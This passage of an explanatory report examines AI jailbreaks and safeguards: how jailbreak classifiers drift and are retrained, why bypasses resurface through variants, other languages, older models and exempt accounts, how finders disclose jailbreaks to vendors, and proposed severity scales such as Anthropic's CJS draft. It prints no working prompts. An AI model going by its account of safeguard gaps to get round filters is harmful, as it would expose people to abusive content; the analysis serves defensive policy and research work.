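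The researchers trained a classifier on human-labeled data from the first month and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared it with classifiers they retrained every week, holding the false positive rate constant because any filter can catch more attacks by blocking more prompts overall.

| Training | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
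|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At the stricter setting, weekly retraining reduced misses from 42 to 3 in every 1,000 attacks. The classifier did just as well when trained on its own labels as when people labeled every new prompt. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the previous week's classifier could label nearly all of each week's new prompts correctly.

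Self-training depended on having enough human labels at the start. When the researchers used only one week of human labels and retrained monthly, the self-taught classifier missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. A classifier they never retrained missed 4.5%, so the monthly updates barely helped. Retraining only on the prompts that were hardest for the classifier, to save money, did slightly worse than not retraining at all.

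Completely new attacks are a bigger problem. The researchers tested two automated methods that produce prompts unlike any in the dataset. Of the attacks that drew harmful answers, the retrained classifier caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other. Active monitoring caught more, 51% and 79%, because it tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. A vendor could use active monitoring to find new attacks, then add them to the classifier's training data.

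The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. People who trade jailbreaks notice when a prompt stops working, so a detector in real use may go out of date faster than this one did.

### Why bypasses come back

Variants survive mainly because many people look for them. Suppose a patch stops 95% of rewordings, and 100 people each try a different one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Whoever succeeds posts the new wording, and the others can copy it. The vendor's report that its patch blocks 95% of variants can therefore be accurate even when nearly everyone in the forum has a working prompt.

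A classifier also leaves the model able to produce the forbidden output, and recognizes only some of the ways people ask for it. Some jailbreaks exploit an ability that makes the model useful, such as following complicated instructions, so the vendor can't simply remove it. Anthropic acknowledges that these jailbreaks may have no near-term fix.

Other languages create a similar gap. The one threat Sangfor's system failed to handle was an attack in a language with little training data. The AI models that write the system's training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor, two attempts at a patch failed, and staff had to take over. A vendor that tests its patch only in English may never discover the problem, although users who speak the language could find it easily.

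The same model often runs in several products, and a patch may cover only one of them. X's first restrictions on Grok's public account did not apply to Grok's app or website. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time weapons classifiers. It also released Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. These exemptions serve legitimate work, but they make a stolen key from an exempt account more valuable, which is presumably why Anthropic pays people to watch for leaked keys from exempt organizations.

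A patch can also fail because users can switch to an older model. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report that led to its Fable 5 patch, it found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of a software exploit. Anyone the new classifier blocked could have used one of those models instead. An image vendor that keeps an old version available for business customers has the same problem, unless it applies the new filter to both versions.

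A new release can also bring a bypass back. Some classifiers read a model's internal activations, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain these for each new version of the model. A vendor that forgets to do so could weaken its safeguard when it upgrades the model. Updating only the filter can also make it worse at catching other attacks. After Sangfor retrained its filter to catch one type of misinformation, the filter's F1 score on an unrelated set of jailbreaks fell from 78.2 to 70.8. The company's release test wouldn't have prevented this, because it covers only threats the filter has already been trained to catch, and training on that type of jailbreak came four updates later.

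## Should the finder of a bypass publish it, report it or withhold it?

A finder whose bypass is still secret should usually report it privately, agree on a publication date with the vendor, and then publish the findings without the working prompt. Security researchers have handled software flaws roughly this way for decades. It is harder with AI vendors, because some have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks and others pay for them only if the finder promises not to discuss them. Once a prompt is already circulating, secrecy protects very little, and the finder's main problem is getting the vendor's attention.

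### How coordinated disclosure works in software

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes only after an agreed time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the traditional embargo as lasting a few months, during which the finder could still warn other affected companies. The company writes a patch, its customers install it, and the finder gets public credit. The deadline gives the finder some leverage, since a company that does nothing will have to explain itself once the finder publishes the flaw.

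When several companies share a flaw, a coordinator can handle its disclosure. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It takes reports, contacts the affected companies and publishes advisories, so no single company can keep a finding secret.

OpenAI follows similar rules when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, it prefers private reports and avoids public trackers by default. It generally doesn't take part in bounty programs, although it asks people who find biological jailbreaks to join its own.

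### Does it work for jailbreaks?

One jailbreak can work on many vendors' models, just as one software bug can affect many vendors' products. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a recent disclosure involving many parties with that of an older bug Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the internet's address book. She expects more such cases as people use AI to audit the same widely used code.

CERT/CC tried this approach on jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two techniques, the first of which affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC notified five vendors on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published a general description on April 25, which gave most vendors 50 days to respond and X 17.

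It's hard to tell how well this worked. CERT/CC reports that vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement from only one of them, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture. CERT/CC lists the status of the other six vendors it notified as "unknown".

A shared deadline also gets harder to meet as the number of vendors grows. If each of eight vendors has a 90% chance of patching in time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight do is 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, the finder must either publish before every vendor has patched or make the vendors that have finished wait for the rest.

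The lack of a complete fix causes more trouble. Software and hardware have unfixable flaws too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues*, reports one that became public in June, but exploiting it requires a physical attack that is very difficult to carry out. A jailbreak prompt may take no skill to use, and a patch that stops the reported wording may miss its variants.

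This makes it hard to agree on whether a vendor has fixed a jailbreak. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". The researcher later retried one of them and says the same prompts still worked. This is one person's account, and a prompt can fail in one test and succeed in the next. A finder and a vendor could avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a test beforehand. For example, the finder could hold back a few variants and check whether the patch stops those too.

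The biggest difference between disclosing a jailbreak and disclosing a software flaw is that the jailbreak prompt is itself a working attack, which anyone can paste into a chatbot. A software advisory can describe a flaw without including an exploit. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or from the patch, but that takes some work.

Users of a hosted model don't have to install the patch themselves. If the vendor has blocked a prompt and its likely variants, publishing the prompt afterward does less harm than publishing a software exploit on the day of the patch, when many people haven't updated yet. But the prompt might still work on other models.

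### The case for publishing

Publicity can make a slow vendor act, as it apparently did when the BBC asked OpenAI about Mindgard's findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a similar effect at Anthropic, which opened an unusually permissive channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks after the US government restricted Fable 5. Anthropic's bounty program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons remained closed and secret. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. They may be right, but another explanation is that Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy about weapons, because nobody can withdraw published instructions for a weapon, whereas a company can repair software after someone publishes a flaw in it.

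Publishing a bypass to pressure the vendor reduces total use only if it speeds up the patch by a larger factor than it increases daily use. Suppose 20 people a day use an obscure bypass and the vendor would take 60 days to patch it after a private report, for a total of 1,200 uses. If the finder posts the prompt instead, the vendor patches it in 5 days, but 2,000 people a day use it in the meantime, for a total of 10,000 uses. The patch comes 12 times faster, but daily use is 100 times higher.

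Publicizing a bypass may be the better choice when the prompt is already popular. Hypothetically, if a prompt is used 2,000 times a day and a patch takes 60 days, it will be used 120,000 times before it is fixed. If publicity doubles daily use to 4,000 but gets a patch in 5 days, the total is only 20,000. The same person might therefore reasonably keep quiet about an obscure bypass and call a journalist about a popular one.

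A finder can also tell a journalist about the bypass without the prompt being published. The BBC got a response from OpenAI without printing the harmful wording. This puts most of the same pressure on the company as publishing the prompt would, with much less reuse, though it works less well when the harmful version closely resembles a prompt that is already viral.

Another argument for publishing is that the public deserves a warning. Software users can act on a warning by installing an update or turning off a feature. A person whose photograph is online can do little about an image generator bypass except perhaps remove the photograph, and a warning to do that needn't include the prompt. Schools and businesses can make better use of the information because they choose which products to provide.

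Researchers have a better claim to the exact wording. They need real prompts to test defenses, and many jailbreak studies so far have relied on openly posted ones. A vendor's claim to have fixed a problem also means little if nobody else can check it. But the finder can share the prompt privately with a few researchers, or publish only the results. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, for example, reports how 23 models responded to a jailbreak without releasing the prompt. Its author had begun disclosing the jailbreak to vendors in September 2025.

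Defenders of open posting can also argue that attackers already have the prompt. That is sometimes true, but a private group of users is much smaller than the audience on X. People who might misuse a prompt also aren't all equally determined. Many who would never search for a way to digitally undress a classmate might try one that appeared in their feed.

If a finder posts a prompt for making sexual pictures of real people, the people depicted bear most of the harm and have no say in the decision. Even a patch the next morning comes too late for anyone depicted that night. For this type of bypass, threatening to publish if the vendor ignores a report is a poor tactic, because carrying out the threat mainly hurts people other than the vendor. The finder can instead go to a regulator, a coordinator or the press.

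### Why finders give up on private reports

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave have both tried to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers before release and for governments afterward. FAR.AI might win some of the work the pair's proposals would create, but their complaints are specific enough to take seriously.

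In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave, who has personal contacts at many developers, finds that they listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

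They identify three problems with reporting jailbreaks to vendors. Many vendors have no official route for these reports. Where a route exists, it usually requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder from discussing the findings. Vendors also grade the reports themselves, often by rules that the finder can't see. A vendor that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor.

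The NDAs are the most serious departure from software practice because they have no end date. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid disclosing even jailbreaks the company has resolved, unless it expressly consents. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second vendor whose model has the same weakness. A finder who signs therefore gives up the right to publish after a deadline, which was the only leverage that coordinated disclosure gave them.

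They also suspect that vendors ignore some reports out of fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could help prove negligence. That incentive may exist, but ignoring a report doesn't remove the record, because the finder still has the email.

Their remedy has two stages. Vendors could make four changes now:

- Let participants publish a general account after a fix or a reasonable delay, and allow them to tell governments and other affected vendors. The NDA would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts.
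- Publish the rules for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and across many types of harm, instead of running contests of a month or two on narrow topics.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and defenses with other vendors.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. It would check finders' identities, grade reports, notify every affected vendor and relevant government body at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterward it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the vendors supply, and release statistics on how long each model took to fix.

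Most of this would suit image generators, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. The embargo should probably be shorter, because a vendor that can retrain a classifier within ten days doesn't need months, and a prompt for sexual pictures can hurt somebody every day it works. The clearinghouse would have to pass on reports within hours to be useful against a prompt that is already viral. It would also depend on vendors agreeing to take part, including those that currently don't answer their email.

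### What the vendors accept

OpenAI has long considered most jailbreaks unsuitable for a bounty. Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI-23-1772* (2023) describes a bypass that made ChatGPT give forbidden information about the people or things in a picture. The group reported it on December 5, 2023, and OpenAI replied the same day that it was out of scope. In its 2024 terms on Bugcrowd, a site that runs bounty programs, OpenAI explained that safety problems in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

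OpenAI's (2026) public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The announcement doesn't mention image generation. A prompt that produces sexual pictures of real people clearly leads to harm, but the victim usually isn't the user, and the vendor may have no discrete step to fix the flaw. A finder therefore couldn't know in advance whether such a report would qualify.

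Reliability could be another obstacle to reporting a bypass. OpenAI accepts reports of certain attacks on its AI agents only if the attacks work at least half the time. If it applied the same rule to image prompts, it would reject one that works 5% of the time, even though a patient user could get a forbidden picture with it within an evening.

OpenAI pays well for one type of jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology contest into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Finders must apply and sign an NDA. OpenAI doesn't promise a response time in either of its announcements.

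Anthropic has more routes for reporting jailbreaks, and their terms differ widely. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires an application and an NDA. The newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 pays nothing, but it is open to anyone and requires no NDA. Participants can tell other vendors, and they can publish once Anthropic has agreed on the timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes the content of model answers from its security program but gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the same address.

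Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* adds a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a finder outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. That claim is too strong for Anthropic if the form is still in use, although submitting it doesn't guarantee a reply.

Google's AI bounty program covers some prompt-based attacks but directs reports about forbidden content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two alternatives, a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a legal complaint form on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method used to get a harmful answer. xAI also excludes model problems from its bounty and directs reports of them to the email address that Barton-Cooper used.

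A person who finds an image generator bypass therefore has these options:

| Vendor | Closest route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Content report form or Safety Bug Bounty | The bounty accepts jailbreaks only as exceptions |
| Anthropic | Email address for safety reports | The bounties cover weapons and cybersecurity |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | The finder can report an output but not the method |
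| xAI | Email address for safety reports | Barton-Cooper's report got only an automated reply |

Legal protection is also uncertain. Testing a safeguard usually means asking for forbidden output, which breaks the vendor's usage rules. Some companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not apply where the security program excludes jailbreaks. The bounty site HackerOne lists a general safe harbor as in force for a security program that Anthropic has since closed, but the field for an AI safe harbor is blank. Leaving the field blank doesn't amount to refusing protection, but a cautious researcher would want a clearer answer.

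### One report for every vendor

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They adopt the idea, from a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, that a reporting system should accept any flaw, whether it concerns security, safety or some other unwanted effect. Someone who found a bypass that makes an image generator produce sexual pictures could then report it without arguing over whether it is a "vulnerability".

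Among the 12 systems, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields, while one run by the research organization MITRE has 53. Only three systems let the finder stay anonymous. Only two, CERT/CC's and Google's, collect information on whether the flaw is already public, although the people who receive reports told the researchers they need this to decide what is urgent. Without it, a vendor could easily give a viral prompt the same priority as one that a single person knows about.

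Reporting a bypass is harder when it produces sexual images of children. Possessing such an image can be a crime even if the finder made it by accident and wants to report it, so attaching it as evidence could be a crime too. Longpre and colleagues note that image and video generators are particularly prone to this failure, yet only one of the 12 systems comes with any guidance about it.

The reporting tool FLARE-AI first checks whether a report involves sexual images of children. If it does, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Everyone else fills in six required fields, with up to 30 available, and chooses who should receive the report. The tool doesn't store reports by default, which matters because a central collection of unpatched jailbreaks would attract thieves.

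A better reporting form could save a finder a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. They also say that many jailbreaks are posted on social media because reporting channels are hard to find. That is probably true of some researchers, but a better form won't stop people who post prompts for attention or money.

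At its launch on July 1, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. It can send a report to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalog that software companies use to track vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster patches.

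### When a habitual publisher holds back

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually posts working prompts openly, but in July 2026 Pliny withheld a technique said to work on all major models, out of concern that it could lead to more bans on models. The concern was understandable because, according to Anthropic, the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon reported a much more limited jailbreak, and had lifted them only on June 30.

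Withholding a bypass prevents immediate copying, but it also prevents others from checking whether the technique works as widely as Pliny believes. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a similar problem in an earlier dispute, where neither side offered much evidence that others could reproduce. Without such evidence, people tend to believe whichever side they already trust.

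Somebody else may also discover a withheld technique. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports that Pliny independently published a jailbreak using similar methods shortly after the paper's author had found one. Suppose the chance that somebody else discovers a withheld technique is 1% a day. The chance that somebody has found it is then 39% after 50 days and 97% after a year. If the finder has told the vendors, they can prepare a patch in the meantime. If the finder has told nobody, the next person to discover it may sell or post it before the vendors know to prepare one.

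## Which bypasses need fixing first?

A vendor should first fix the bypass that will do the most harm while it stays open. It needs a way to rank bypasses because it can't stop them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in response to the dispute over Fable 5. The scale covers only cyberattacks, and its central idea works badly for sexual pictures of real people.

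### Four scores and a sum

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

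An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many |
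| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to get from the recipe to a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the recipe? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or might as well be |

The capability gain axis depends on whether the answers would help a skilled hacker, while the ease of weaponization axis depends on how good the attacker must be at handling chatbots. A jailbreak could be trivial to run and still give a professional nothing useful. Unreliable answers also lower the capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the good ones.

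The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

The sum needs that exception because a famous, effortless and widely applicable jailbreak could otherwise get a high total even if it gave attackers only information they could already get from a free scanner. If each extra point stands for a several-fold increase in risk, adding points amounts to multiplying risks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should therefore multiply the total risk by zero, but no ordinary score can do that in a sum.

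Assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible grounds for raising it:

- A single output is dangerous enough to demand a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.
- The jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model, so no patch is likely soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unpatched ones to create a materially worse risk.

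The most severe jailbreak shouldn't always be fixed first. Under the second ground, a jailbreak with no available patch is more severe because it will stay open for longer. But if the vendor can close a moderate one this afternoon with a retrained classifier, it shouldn't delay that patch for months while it researches the severe one.

### One jailbreak, scored twice

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find one common class of flaw in web software. The model's answers help specialists somewhat, and the jailbreak usually works within a few tries. At first only a trusted reporter and the vendor know about it. A month later somebody posts it on X.

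Capability gain has a maximum of 4. Suppose, for this example, that the other axes do too:

| Axis | Known only to a trusted reporter | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **11** |

The post adds four points to the total, although the model hasn't changed. Ease of weaponization stays the same because the assessor scores it as if the attacker already had the recipe. The level rises only if the four points put the total past the cutoff for the next band. If the capability gain had been zero, the jailbreak would have been at CJS-0 both before and after the post.

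A public jailbreak reasonably scores higher, since more people can use it. But a vendor that uses the score to decide what to patch will give private reports a low priority, even though patching those could prevent nearly all of the harm. The scale also lets a finder who thinks the vendor is ignoring a report make the jailbreak officially more severe by posting it.

A vendor could avoid both problems by scoring how discoverable the jailbreak is likely to be next month. If there is a 1% chance each day that it leaks or somebody else finds it, the chance that it is public within 30 days is about 26%, and its expected discoverability score by then is about 1, not 0. The chance would be much higher for a jailbreak that a dozen people on a Discord server already share.

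### Comparison with the scale for software flaws

Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the specification from FIRST, the nonprofit that owns CVSS, divides the measurements into four groups: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users. The Threat group covers what changes over time, and the Environmental group covers what is particular to one user's systems.

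CVSS and CJS treat missing information in opposite ways. The base CVSS score uses worst-case values for threat and environment, so an organization that enters the real values will often get a lower score. The CJS total is a minimum, and judgment can only raise the level. CJS also has no equivalent of CVSS's Environmental metric group.

The bigger difference is what the two scales measure. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a logging tool used by Java software around the world. NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines somebody jailbreaking a model to find the flaw in December 2021, assuming nothing else could find it then, and somebody doing the same today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing both times, but the first jailbreak is severe and today's is rated CJS-0.

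The 10 and the 0 are consistent because CVSS describes the danger to a server that still runs the flawed version of the tool, which is as great as ever, while CJS measures only what the jailbreak adds to that danger. A CJS rating can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, so a vendor would have to rescore old jailbreaks as other tools improve.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning in deciding what Fable 5 may do. Its classifiers are meant to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so defenders can repair it.

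### What practitioners object to

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns that the AI industry could repeat the mistakes security teams made with CVSS. For years the US government set its agencies' patching deadlines mainly by CVSS base scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the vulnerable system. The newsletter cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

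Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require. Jailbreaks of hosted models should be easier to forecast, because a model's vendor can search its own traffic for a known prompt and see whether use is rising, while software companies mostly have to infer exploitation from outside data.

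The newsletter's other technical complaint is that the draft doesn't account for where a model is used. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a level when the rubric underestimates the risk. But that doesn't tell a business how serious a jailbreak is for its own chatbot, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't make that assessment themselves, just as most didn't with CVSS.

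It also matters who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that vendors already dispute the severity of reports, and giving a report a zero for capability gain would be a convenient way to dismiss it. With a public rubric, the two sides would at least have to argue about a particular score on a particular axis.

Resilient Cyber calls for a neutral body to own the scale, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP has been developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers much more than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and government agencies, so a move to OWASP would reduce the vendors' influence without removing it.

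Intigriti, which runs bounty programs, argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS is the right tool for many security flaws in AI products, but that safety problems should be scored to suit each customer. That would help a company whose main worry is sexual images, but it would also make one vendor's "high" rating harder to compare with another's.

Rival scales can already disagree about the direction in which a fact should move the score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an organization that pays bounties for jailbreaks, calculates a score from 0 to 10:

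*score* = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*D*)

*V* and *M* reflect how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, *F* how flexible it is across subjects, and *D* how dangerous its outputs are. If each runs from 0 to 1, a jailbreak that works on every vendor's models gets up to four extra points. That breadth might lower its score on the CJS scale, if assessors count the other models among the tools attackers already have. Posting a prompt publicly can add a lot to a CJS total, but 0DIN's formula has no term for it.

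### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, describes it as similar to CVSS and says it grades how much capability a jailbreak adds, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy.

Those three closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft but leave out discoverability. The three-item description is too brief to show whether the Forum dropped discoverability or counts publicity as part of how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. If the Forum dropped it, a secret prompt and a viral one could get the same rating.

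In one of its reports, the Frontier Model Forum lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, which makes Grok. A rating that all six members used would reduce the fragmentation that Resilient Cyber fears, although membership doesn't prove that each company has endorsed this one. A shared rating also wouldn't resolve the objection about vendors grading themselves.

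Although the history of CVSS is a reason to be careful with deadlines, a rating also does little for the public without one, because the vendor can take as long to fix a "critical" bypass as a "low" one. Ferreira's three items don't include a response time.

### Why the logic fails for image abuse

Anthropic designed CJS for cyberattacks and does not claim that it suits images. If a vendor applied the same logic to images, a prompt for sexual deepfakes would probably get the lowest possible rating. This is an inference from the rules. The first axis measures capability gain, which would be zero because other tools already make such pictures. Scoring would then stop before the assessor considered that the prompt is all over social media and works on the first try.

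Even if scoring continued, the breadth score would depend on how breadth is defined. A prompt that only undresses people in photographs performs one task, which suggests a low score. But the draft also counts distinct targets, and the prompt may work on anyone whose photograph is online, so a vendor could also defend a high score.

The case for giving such a prompt a low rating has some merit. If people can get the same picture elsewhere, a patch may only send them to another product, and the vendor's staff could have spent the time blocking something that attackers can't get anywhere else. But the argument has three weaknesses.

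How many people use a tool depends on more than whether it exists. People could make sexual deepfakes long before the surge on Grok, but by then asking for them had become easier and more people saw others asking.

Second, Anthropic tolerates flaw-finding that other models can already do because defenders may use it to repair the flaw, but a deepfake doesn't help the woman it depicts. The ransomware rule in Anthropic's document fits her case better. Its classifiers are meant to block every request to write ransomware, even if many other tools can write it, because ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders. By that test, sexual images of real people made without their consent should also be blocked, even if other products will make them.

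The third weakness is that every vendor can use the same excuse. If five image generators share a bypass, the rule lets each company point to the other four, rate its own capability gain at zero and leave the bypass open. This matters less for software flaws, because defenders can use all five models to find and repair them.

0DIN's formula does somewhat better, though it still gives narrow prompts lower scores. A narrow prompt with the most dangerous possible output would get no points for flexibility, 3 for danger, and up to 4 for the number of vendors and models affected, for a total between 3 and 7.

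### What a scale for images would have to count

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, include non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that general-purpose AI already causes. A scale for this harm would have to count people more than capabilities. One possible measure is the number of harmful pictures that a patch would prevent each day:

*prevented* = *a* × *s* × *r* × (1 − *e*)

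Here *a* is the number of attempts a day, *s* is the share that succeed, *r* is the share of the resulting pictures that show a real person without consent, and *e* is the share that users would have made elsewhere if the vendor had blocked them.

Suppose people try a deepfake prompt 2,000 times a day and it works 30% of the time, producing 600 pictures, and 90% of those (540) show real people without consent. If 70% of the 540 would have been made with another product anyway, a patch still prevents 162 a day, or 1,134 a week. The zero-gain rule in effect sets *e* to 100% as soon as another tool exists.

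The vendor can get *a* from its own records and *s* by testing the prompt. It can't observe consent, but it can count how often users attach a photo of someone and treat that as a warning sign. The hardest number to find is *e*, because no vendor sees what users do after they leave.

The count would also need to be weighted by harm. A picture that reaches a victim's whole school does more damage than one its maker deletes, so the same prompt is worse on an account that posts its results publicly, as Grok's did, than in a private app. The rating for a bypass that produces sexual images of children probably shouldn't depend on a weighted count. A vendor could give any such bypass the top rating automatically, much as Anthropic's draft lets a single dangerous output raise a level.

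Such a measure can change priorities a good deal. Suppose the "restore" joke gets 50,000 attempts a day and 1% of them produce gore, which makes 500 disturbing pictures of people who don't exist. The deepfake prompt above gets 2,000 attempts a day and almost no press coverage. If the vendor can work on only one of them today, it should patch the deepfake prompt. Even if 90% of that prompt's users would go elsewhere, the patch would still prevent 54 pictures of real people every day.

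## What does the law require of the model vendor?

The clearest legal duty to patch a bypass comes from an EU ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers image generators that make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and a vendor can violate it by ignoring reports of such misuse. But the ban sets no specific deadline for a patch. Most other rules concern much larger disasters or let governments and victims sue after the harm. The strongest known state response to a bypass, the US order against Claude Fable 5, relied on export law and did not concern images.

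| Rule | Covers image generators? | Requires monitoring after release? | Sets a deadline for a fix? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | Yes | In effect, because vendors must correct misuse | No, but an order can set one | The EU's AI Office or national authorities |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, but the strictest apply only to the largest models | Yes, for the largest models | No | The AI Office |
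| EU product liability directive | Probably | Indirectly, through liability for missing updates | No | Courts, when injured people sue |
| California's SB 53 | Only the largest models, for catastrophic risks | Yes, through incident reports | No | The state's attorney general |
| US state consumer protection laws | Yes | No | No | Mainly attorneys general |

### The EU ban on sexual deepfake generators

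The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, two months after the surge of sexual images on Grok. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* contains the final text.

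The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A vendor breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for making such content. A vendor of an ordinary image generator can break it too, if three things are true:

- The system's design or abilities make such content a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
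- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
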